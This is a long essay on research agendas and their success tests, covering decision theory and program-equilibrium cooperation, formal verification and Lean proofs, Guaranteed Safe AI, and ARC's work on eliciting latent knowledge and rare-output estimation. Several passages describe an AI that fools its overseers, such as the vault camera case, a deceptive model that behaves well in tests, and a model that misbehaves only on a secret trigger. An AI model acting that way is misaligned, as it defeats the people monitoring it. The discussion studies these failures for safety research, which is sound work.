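Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, thinks the field has stalled partly because people say one theory beats another without defining what counts as doing well. He finds examples on both sides of the debate over Newcomb's problem. For his own test, he imagines a policymaker who decides which theory everyone follows, and asks which choice would give people the most utility on average.

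Suppose everyone moves from EDT to CDT, and this raises by Δ the chance that the predictor expects them to take both boxes. Each person gains $1,000 from box A and loses Δ × $1,000,000 on average from box B. If people's beliefs are accurate, CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor looks only at things like age and sex, which a change of theory can't affect, Δ is 0 and CDT does better by $1,000. If the theory completely determines the prediction, Δ is 1 and EDT does better by $999,000.

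This replaces a clash of intuitions with something we could in principle measure. A supporter of CDT can still reject the yardstick, because she wants to know what to do in front of the boxes, not which theory a government should teach. Sjölander doesn't expect everyone to accept the yardstick, but asks critics to propose their own.

Simulations have a similar problem. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) made FDT compete directly against the other theories and reported that it did well. But the winner depends on which situations the programmer includes, so a critic could ask for different ones.

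### Programs that read each other's code

One question from the same line of work had a much better test. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. Earlier researchers had shown that a program could safely cooperate with an exact copy of itself, but with this approach a trivial difference in the code makes both programs defect. If each program instead simulates the other, neither simulation ever finishes.

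In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) wanted a program that was *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. They also wanted its cooperation to be robust, so that it doesn't require the opponent to have identical code.

Their simplest solution is FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it. Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, which is less obvious because each needs a proof about the other first. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement is true if it has a proof. Löb's theorem then implies that a proof exists, just as it did for the program that took the $5. A second program, PrudentBot, also cooperates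 with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that cooperate with everyone.

Two of the researchers wrote a program that checked the results. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and thinks FDT is nonsense can accept all of those results.

Others have built on this work. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extended the cooperation result to programs with limited resources. Later work left open what would happen when two proof-searching programs, DupocBot and CupodBot, played each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled this question with a computer-checked proof.

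People with other goals also study programs that read each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write such programs and found that both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes FairBot, then replaces its formal proofs with a language model's reading of the opponent's code. This is some evidence of a payoff, but the 2014 proof is not solely responsible for it, because both projects also rely on Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work on games between programs.

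This success also had limits. Barasz and colleagues looked for a way to define the best program. No program does best against every opponent, because for any program someone can write an opponent that defects only against that one. They found obstacles to weaker definitions too, and listed the question first among five open problems. They also warned that perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial, so their theorems don't show that rational agents in general will cooperate.

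### Whether new puzzles count as progress

By 2023, Wei Dai, who invented UDT, was unsure whether it was even on the right track. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists seven major problems where there had once been one. They include logical counterfactuals and the question of how people, who can't read their own source code, should reason about whether their decisions match someone else's. As far as Dai knew, nobody had definitively solved any of the seven. Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory by then.

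Another problem on the list is awkward for anyone who judges theories by the utility they achieve. Suppose most of a population follows UDT and a few people follow CDT, but nobody can tell who is who. Random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once. The CDT followers do better, because they defect while most of their partners cooperate.

Dai thinks MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting all this as a discovery that decision theory is stranger than anyone had realised. Other defenders also see finding puzzles as progress. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show that people do something when they choose that nobody can yet write down, not because they worry that future AIs will take the wrong banknote. This is a reasonable defence, and a puzzle that breaks a popular theory teaches people something. But an agenda whose subproblems multiply without end would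 also produce puzzles, so it helps to ask which puzzles or answers anyone has ruled out for good.

Work on decision theory has produced some results. The program in the five-and-ten problem provably fails, and adding a little uncertainty doesn't fix the problem in general. Programs can cooperate safely without being identical, and no program can be best against every opponent. The argument about binding oneself in advance shows, on CDT's own terms, that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion before the prediction is made. UDT gives the best plan for a single player who can list every way the game might go, although this is almost true by definition.

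None of these results settles what to do about Newcomb's boxes, the blackmailer or the bomb. Someone who had firm views on such cases in 2009 could keep them today without contradicting a theorem. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reflects this in its test questions, labelling one about cooperating with an exact copy of oneself "attitude" and one about whether to wear a sleep mask during a version of Newcomb's problem "capability". People can often agree on what a theory recommends while disagreeing about whether to follow it.

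Before researchers start work on a subproblem, they should be able to name a result that their critics would have to accept. "Write a program that nobody can exploit and that cooperates with differently written versions of itself" meets this standard, but "find the correct decision theory" doesn't. If they can't name such a result yet, the project may still deserve some time, but its first task should be to find a test.

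They also need to check that solving the precise problem still helps with the vague one it replaced. Nobody has proved that FairBot brings us closer to knowing how an AI should choose, so the arrow between those two problems is "argued for" at best.

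## Finding where the chain stops: formal verification

Even when every subproblem has a good success test, the chain still needs a stopping point, and the researchers proposing an agenda should be able to say what it is. Formal verification is a useful example because its regress is obvious and engineers have ended most of it, although critics said early on that it couldn't end.

In formal verification, engineers write a *specification*, a mathematical statement of what a program must do, and then prove that the program meets it. The proof covers every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. These proofs are usually too long and tedious for people to check reliably, so a computer checks them.

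Specifications are easy to get wrong. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

So someone has to check the specification. The program that checks the proof may also have bugs, as may the processor and the compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions. Engineers could verify each of these, but each new proof would need its own specification and a checker.

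### Two arguments that it couldn't work

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that advocates of program verification misunderstood why people believe proofs. They said mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to each other, simplifying it and using the result elsewhere. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, because such proofs would be long and extremely dull. They added that real programs have complicated specifications and keep changing.

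In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), James Fetzer argued that completely reliable verification is "not even a theoretical possibility". His objection was that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is a mathematical object, but can't guarantee what a program will do when it runs on a machine, because that is a physical process.

Fetzer was right that certainty is impossible, but an engineer's calculations for a bridge can't provide it either, and people still want those done. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made the more worrying prediction that proofs about programs would add little confidence in practice.

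### Shrinking what people must trust

Robin Milner had found much of the answer in the 1970s. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, recalls that Milner designed a programming language for proof assistants, the programs people use to write machine-checked proofs. The language let him give one small part of a proof assistant, the *kernel*, sole power to create theorems, and the kernel does so only by applying the rules of logic. The rest of the program can search for proofs by any method. A bug there may waste time, but it can't produce a false theorem.

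So nobody has to read the long, dull proof. People have to trust the kernel instead, which is small enough for experts to study and also checks everyone else's proofs. Experts can still carry out the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis cared about, but on the kernel instead of each proof.

Gerwin Klein and colleagues used this approach on a real operating system kernel in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). This kind of kernel, which is unrelated to a proof kernel, controls what other programs can do with the memory and hardware. seL4 is very small, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The team wrote an abstract specification of what it should do and a more detailed one that could run as a program. They then proved that the detailed version does only what the abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the detailed version allows.

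The seL4 proof came to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, nine of which were spent on tools and libraries that other projects could use. Designing and writing seL4 took only 2.2 person-years. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the code, and the verification found another 144.

The work also improved the specifications. The first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the detailed one, roughly half of them because of errors in the algorithms or design. Attempting a proof is therefore a fairly good test of a specification, but it only catches errors that get in the way of the proof, so the program that returns an empty list would have passed.

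Klein and colleagues stated that their proof assumed the compiler, the assembly code, the startup code and the hardware all worked correctly. This gave later researchers specific assumptions to remove, and in 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein removed the one about the compiler by checking the compiled code against the C code. In a US defence research programme, seL4 later withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Ammann cites the programme in *Safeguarded AI* as evidence that verification can work outside the laboratory.

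### Where the remaining bugs were

Xavier Leroy's *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009) describes CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program says it should. The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines. About a tenth of those lines describe what programs in the relevant languages mean, and the theorem can be trusted only as far as these descriptions are accurate.

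Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If two compiled versions gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

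CompCert's wrong-code errors came from a part that Leroy hadn't verified. After he fixed them, about six years of processor time spent on testing turned up no more, and the team never found in CompCert the kind of optimisation errors they had found in every other compiler they tested. They did find a mistake in its description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that the processor can't represent. The mistake did little harm because the assembler, the program that runs next, rejected the instruction. But the proof couldn't have caught the mistake, because it relied on the same description.

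Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined three verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong answers. Eleven of the bugs were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

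The systems crashed even though people had called them verified. I think the proofs still held and the assumptions around them needed testing, which is much easier once someone has written those assumptions down.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody has to read

Formal proofs have since become much faster to produce. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, compares two of them. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. Anthropic's AI wrote its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days. Because no person has written or read so many of these lines, confidence in the proof depends heavily on the kernel that checks it.

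In July 2026 the kernel of Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI help. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, which made it possible to prove a contradiction and therefore anything. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

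The false proof had also passed nanoda, a separately written checker, because the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its developers had copied that part of the design. Backup checkers, like backup routes in a research agenda, help less when they share a weakness. Paulson, writing that week, knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI security system had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

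Lean's developers then verified a proof checker called con-leche. Claude wrote it and proved it consistent under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of the developers (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The official Lean kernel checked that proof. Although this looks circular, a mistake in con-leche's code could make it accept a false theorem only if the official kernel had also wrongly accepted the proof that con-leche has no such mistake.

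The consistency proof still assumes that set theory is free of contradiction, and Gödel's work implies that some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. The compiler that builds con-leche could also have a bug, so the developers wrote a second version, con-ron, in another programming language. Each step like this reduces the remaining doubt but never eliminates it.

The new checkers soon had an important proof to check. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line, AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected with the prime numbers. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

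People checking the proof had to confirm four things: that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement and not some other one, and that the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools compared its theorem with the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In case the original contained something malicious, several checkers then tested a copy of the proof in a format that can't run code, and they accepted it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of these checkers, con-leche, took three and a quarter minutes.

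The formal statement was an almost ideal success test. Its one-line claim is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number (−2, −4, −6, …), then the real part of s is ½. A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, but experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave the formal statement well before there was a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit one.

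### When the statement is the hard part

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's last theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is therefore a counterexample. A Lean expert would spot this quickly. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is much harder to check. Its essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and the best evidence that they are correct is that an AI system proved the theorem from them.

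Sometimes the formal theorem isn't the one people care about. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result about fluid flow doesn't follow the written proof published with it. A valid Lean proof still establishes its own theorem, but it doesn't show that a written argument for that theorem is sound.

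This difference between what someone proved and what people wanted to know is called the *specification gap*. Better kernels don't narrow it. In mathematics the gap is usually small, because mathematicians agree on what their terms mean. It is larger but manageable for a program like seL4, and it may be most of the problem for an AI system acting in the world.

### The proposal to verify AI systems

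David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending verification to AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts: a *world model* that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

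These are all-of subproblems, and the reduction is unusually good. If the world model is accurate, the specification rules out everything harmful and the proof is valid, then the AI is safe, almost by definition. The difficulty is that two of the subproblems are vague and possibly enormous. In Frey's argument about Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, the subproblem was precise, and the doubt was about whether solving it would prove the theorem.

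The verifier is the part that most resembles earlier successes. Ammann's thesis gives the example of a neural network controlling a power grid. Proving directly that the network keeps the grid stable may be impractical, but an AI can search for a *certificate*, such as a quantity that measures how far the grid is from a stable state and that always falls under the network's control. Finding the quantity may be very hard, while checking it is much easier, so people needn't trust the AI that found it. (Some researchers hope that explanations looser than proofs will be enough for neural networks.)

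The certificate still applies only to the grid in the model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that the physical world is too complicated to model well enough for strong guarantees. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. On this view, the proposal moves the difficulty of making AI safe into the world model and the specification.

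Suppose a proof establishes that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 2% chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall chance of a disaster could then still be as high as about 2%. Tightening the proof's bound to one in a billion would barely change that figure, while halving the chance that the model is wrong would roughly halve it.

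Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, answered Dickson and other critics in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argued that the proposal's guarantees were always relative to a world model. That model doesn't have to describe everything, only be good enough for the safety question at hand, and it can allow for uncertainty by including many possibilities. Her later thesis adds a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a backup controller that could take over from the main one.

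This is a good reply for a power grid, where engineers already have decent models and know what a blackout is. It is much weaker for a general-purpose AI that talks to millions of people. The model would have to cover how people respond to what they read, and the specification would have to define which of those responses count as harm. A monitor helps only if the model goes wrong slowly enough for someone to act. Nobody has shown how to build such a model, though the critics haven't shown that it is impossible.

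### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research, has put £59 million into a version of the proposal. Dalrymple designed the programme, which began in mid-2024. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. The agency hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through such gatekeepers.

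The plan has since changed a lot. In November 2025 the programme dropped its machine-learning track just before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the abilities they would have worked on. The track's £18 million went to tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the programme also cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director.

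In a May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. These announcements attribute the changes to the speed of AI progress and to politics, not to world models or specifications turning out to be too hard, so the changes are only weak evidence for Dickson's objection.

Ammann acknowledges in the thesis that as AI produces more of the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore funding research on helping people state their requirements, combining the preferences of people who disagree, and finding hidden assumptions. These are sensible subproblems, but none of them yet ends in anything like a proof checker's kernel.

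Cybersecurity is a more promising place for the chain to stop. A funding call that closed in July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify critical software and others to attack it, which should help find the kind of bugs that Yang and Fonseca found outside the proofs. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall as a first demonstration. It would be useful even to people who think the gatekeeper was never going to work, because engineers can specify fairly exactly which network traffic a firewall should block, though they can't yet specify the ways an AI might harm people that precisely.

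## Testing whether each subproblem is easier than the last: eliciting latent knowledge

Even a chain of subproblems with a good stopping point gets no closer to it if every subproblem is as hard as the one it came from. The engineers who verified seL4 made progress because each proof left them with less to trust.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett dealt with a similar worry about theories of the mind in *Brainstorms* (1978). If a theory explains how a person sees by supposing that a homunculus (a little man) inside her head looks at an image, it still has to explain how the homunculus sees. Dennett allowed homunculi as long as each is stupider than the person or homunculus whose abilities it helps to explain. A mind can then consist of specialists, each made up of stupider homunculi, and so on down to homunculi that only have to answer yes or no, which a switch can do.

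Computer scientists use an exact version of this test to prove that a program will finish. They look for a quantity that falls at every step and can't fall forever. In Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides both 48 and 18, that quantity is the remainder. Dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves 0, so the answer is 6. Each remainder is a whole number smaller than the one before, and none can be below 0, so the method always finishes.

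A fall in the quantity doesn't prove that the process will end, since the sequence 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on falls forever. Nor does a rise prove that it is endless. The process behind the Collatz conjecture halves even numbers and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1. Starting from 27, the numbers climb as high as 9,232 but reach 1 on the 111th step.

The number of open problems is a poor guide to whether a research agenda will finish, as a game described by the logician Raymond Smullyan shows. A box holds balls marked with positive whole numbers. Each time the player removes a ball, she may add as many new ones as she likes, provided they all have lower numbers. She can swap a 3 for a million 2s, and each 2 for a million 1s. But nothing can replace a 1, so the box eventually empties however she plays. A research agenda whose problems multiply will also finish if each new problem is easier than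 the one it replaces by a definite amount, although there could be too many problems to solve in the time available.

The difficulty of a research problem can't be measured directly, so deciding whether a subproblem is easier than its parent takes judgement. It may be easier because it covers fewer cases, requires a weaker result or allows more assumptions, and the person proposing it should be able to say which. Making a problem more precise usually helps, but the precise version can be harder than the vague one.

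### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, has published enough about its work since 2021 for outsiders to compare each subproblem with the one before it. The work began with a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which means getting an AI to report what it knows.

In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. People train it by watching camera footage and rewarding plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the footage would look perfect. But an AI that is good at predicting what happens in the vault may have worked out that the diamond is gone.

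One approach is to train a *reporter*, an extra part that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on cases where they know the answer, but an honest reporter, which translates what the AI knows, would do as well on those cases as a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the footage would say. The two agree whenever the person would be right, which includes all the training cases, and disagree when someone has fooled the person. Good training results therefore don't show which reporter people have trained.

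ARC searched for a better method through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and the breaker describes a plausible situation in which that method would still produce a human simulator. For example, the builder might penalise complicated reporters, hoping that translating is simpler than simulating a whole person. The breaker can reply that the AI may represent the world so differently from people that translating is more complicated. The builder then has to fix the method or drop it.

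This game let ARC reject ideas quickly without training anything. Outsiders could also show that a method failed by finding a counterexample, but a method that survived might have done so only because the breakers hadn't thought of the right one.

ELK passes Dennett's test fairly well. It only requires people to get an AI to be honest about things it already knows, without having to give it good goals or decide what those would be.

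### Explaining networks without proofs

ARC later dropped most of the approaches in its report. From 2022 it relied increasingly on *heuristic explanations*, mathematical accounts of why a neural network behaves as it does. ARC thought formal proof was too strict a standard for neural networks. Heuristic explanations are looser, but still exact enough for a computer to find and use without anyone having to understand them.

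Mathematicians already reason loosely in this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. Near a large number N, roughly one number in ln N is prime. If n being prime had no effect on the chance that n + 2 is prime, about one number in (ln N)² would start a twin pair. Adding up these chances over all numbers gives infinity, so there should be infinitely many pairs. The assumption isn't quite right, because if n is an odd prime then n + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. But correcting for this doesn't change the conclusion. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu looked for general rules for such arguments, which would treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection.

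Heuristic explanations might solve the vault problem. Suppose a computer has an explanation of why the diamond normally appears on camera, which is roughly that the diamond is there. If the diamond one day appears on camera for a different reason, the computer can raise an alarm, even if nobody knows what has gone wrong. ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*.

It is hard to see how finding these explanations would be easier than ELK. ARC's plan relied on a "no-coincidence principle" that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the statement of the fact. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, later wrote that a formal language for such explanations would be revolutionary for mathematics. ARC had replaced its original problem with a harder one, whereas Dennett requires each homunculus to be simpler than the one it helps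 explain.

ARC's 2024 diagram put heuristic explanations at the bottom, supporting everything else. They were meant to distinguish normal from abnormal mechanisms, as in the vault, and to estimate the probability of rare outputs, such as a catastrophic action. ARC listed seven further subproblems under the diagram, including measuring how good an explanation is, deciding which behaviours to spend effort explaining, and ensuring the search for explanations doesn't bias the estimates.

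One reader objected that much depended on the bottom of the diagram, which had no results to support it. He compared it to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from cellular automata (simple grid-based programs), which can be interesting without being the foundation of physics. An ARC researcher called this probably the best critique of the agenda since the work on heuristic explanations began, and admitted that ARC had concentrated too much on one version of the idea.

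The same year, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton ran an early test on real networks, comparing ways of estimating how often small language models produce a given rare output. A method inspired by heuristic explanations beat naive sampling (running the model on random inputs and counting) but not methods based on red-teaming, which search for inputs that produce the output.

ARC replied that searching for inputs that cause misbehavior must sometimes fail. A model might misbehave only when a scrambled version of its input matches a secret code, and no search could find such an input. One could still estimate how often the model misbehaves by treating the scrambled version as random. This is true, but the models with secret codes were hypothetical, and red-teaming did better on the real models.

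### What ARC left for later

A *deferred subproblem* is one that researchers postpone even though the value of their current work depends on solving it. Every long project has some, and waiting until other work has made a problem clearer is often sensible. Deferring becomes worrying when the hard part of every other problem ends up in the same deferred subproblem.

Matolcsi thought this had happened at ARC. In a critique he published in 2025 with ARC's support, he wrote that the team often shelved its hardest questions until it could solve the problem of "empirical regularities". For example, the language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because a man with that name became president. An explanation of the network can't include all that history, so it has to accept some facts about the data without explaining them. But it might then accept "this model behaves nicely whenever we ask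 it to" in the same way, and a deceptive model would also behave nicely in tests.

Demanding deeper explanations causes the opposite problem. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. A program looking for the best explanation of the model might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never explain the deception. Matolcsi knew of no rule that would make the program explain only the dangerous things. He compared ARC's work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one group laying bricks in Liverpool and another working on the road in New York.

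An ARC researcher first answered that a good theory of heuristic explanations would probably be useful regardless of what happened to the larger plan. After more thought, the researcher agreed with Matolcsi that any realistic use in alignment would have to deal with empirical regularities, but still expected the theory to make this easier.

In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote in a longer reply that ARC had once been prepared to accept "a queen is worth nine pawns" without explanation. It now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone, including how much a chess program's chances fall when it loses its queen. Only facts about where the data comes from, such as Obama's name, can go unexplained, and these should be as simple as possible. "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it can't go unexplained. ARC also no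 longer thinks it has to choose which of a model's behaviours to explain. It wants one explanation of the model's whole structure, about as large as the model.

The reply denies that the new plan is a "shell game", and it does set a much clearer test for failure than ARC had in 2025. If ARC can't explain a network that only plays chess, it can no longer blame messy data. The reply also concedes that the plan now looks a lot more ambitious and that the difficulty has moved to its earlier steps. So the deferred subproblem became easier because the current one became harder, like the bulge moving under Armstrong's carpet, although the difficulty is now where people are looking.

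### Matching random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) could be this definite because it had adopted a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* (2025), from ARC, starts with a simple plan for making an AI safe. Developers build a detector that classifies the AI's outputs as catastrophic or not, then train the AI until catastrophes are extremely unlikely. A clever AI might fool the detector, which is essentially the vault problem, but ARC mostly set this weakness aside. It concentrated on another, which remains even with a perfect detector. If catastrophes are very rare, developers who run the AI on random inputs will almost never see one, so they can't tell how likely one is.

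Understanding the structure of the AI and the detector could help. Suppose the detector gives a warning only if three conditions all hold, and each has a one-in-a-million chance. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three chances separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas estimating the combined chance directly would take about 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions always occur together, the true chance is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

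ARC's general conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is more modest. Averaging N random runs of a network gives an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of a single run. For a yes-or-no output that is "yes" half the time, V is 0.25, so 10,000 runs typically give an error of about 0.005. ARC writes ε² for 1/N, so the expected squared error is ε²V.

According to the principle, every type of network has an estimator that does at least as well in about the same computing time, by reasoning from the network's structure. The estimator may use an explanation of the network, which can't be much longer than the network's own list of parameters. Since the explanation could otherwise just contain the answer, the estimator must cope with randomly chosen questions c about the network:

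average over c of (estimate − true value)² ≤ ε² × average over c of V

For practical use, ARC also needs a way to find the explanation while the network is training, without taking much longer than the training itself.

The principle gave ARC a far better test of success, because critics can check by proof or experiment whether a method matches sampling. But the estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator never assumes that inputs it hasn't checked behave like those it has. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Someone relying on samples would estimate 1. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it adjusts the original estimate only for the inputs it has checked until it has an explanation that covers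 the others.

Some special cases of the principle are no easier than the general case. The Alignment Research Center points out that an estimator for universal Turing machines, which can run any program, would also work for every type of network. The center sensibly started with networks whose weights are random.

### The theorem on wide random networks

A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) is a simple kind of neural network that passes a list of n numbers through several layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by a table of weights and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with 0. The network's width is n, and its depth is the number of layers. ARC wanted to take a particular network with random weights and estimate its average output over random inputs.

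Wu, Lecomte and colleagues solved this problem for wide networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), without running any inputs through the networks. Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out how each layer changes it. It describes each distribution by its *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a bell-shaped distribution. Tracking more orders takes longer but gives a better estimate if the network is wide enough.

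One run of the network takes about n² operations in each layer, so sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². The best version of the new method needs time proportional to n/ε², which makes it n times faster, up to a constant. The proof treats the depth as fixed and lets the width grow. It also requires the function in each layer to be a polynomial, and the best version applies only when ε² is at most about 1/n².

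In experiments on networks of width 256, Wu and colleagues' method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using as much compute as about 5,700 samples would take, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%. Sampling with the same compute would usually have found no examples.

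These are good results, and even someone who thinks ARC's safety plan is hopeless can use them. But they concern untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares ARC's goal to a proof by induction, with its theorem as part of the base case. The inductive step would extend the method to trained networks, and Hilton expects it to be much harder.

*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) also gives good methods for several other random problems, again with no learned parameters. When a network has no learned parameters, the estimator doesn't need an explanation of what the network has learned. ARC has spent years looking for such explanations, but its clearest successes are in cases that don't need them. That is reasonable for a base case, but these successes provide little evidence about whether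 the inductive step is possible.

The evidence on trained networks is less encouraging. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes ARC's attempts to understand tiny networks trained on simple tasks. The largest that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed. It has also made partial progress on wide two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer. The explanation of such a network isn't empty, so a full solution would be better evidence for the plan than another theorem about random weights.

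### The public contest

In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to improve on its methods for random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* allowed any method, including sampling, but said ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The contest page on AIcrowd, the host platform, repeated this expectation and added, "but the leaderboard will decide." Few theoretical agendas have made a prediction that outsiders could test so easily.

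The networks in the first main phase were 256 wide and 32 layers deep, and contestants had enough computing time to run each one about 65,000 times. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reported that the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

In *A technique census of Phase 1*, the participant jamesrahenry surveyed the published entries with help from a language model. One team had found that the advantage of the organisers' third-order cumulant method shrank from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32, where the method was also unstable. The fourth-order method ran out of memory. Small errors in each layer's estimated mean did not fade in later layers, so they built up over 32 layers.

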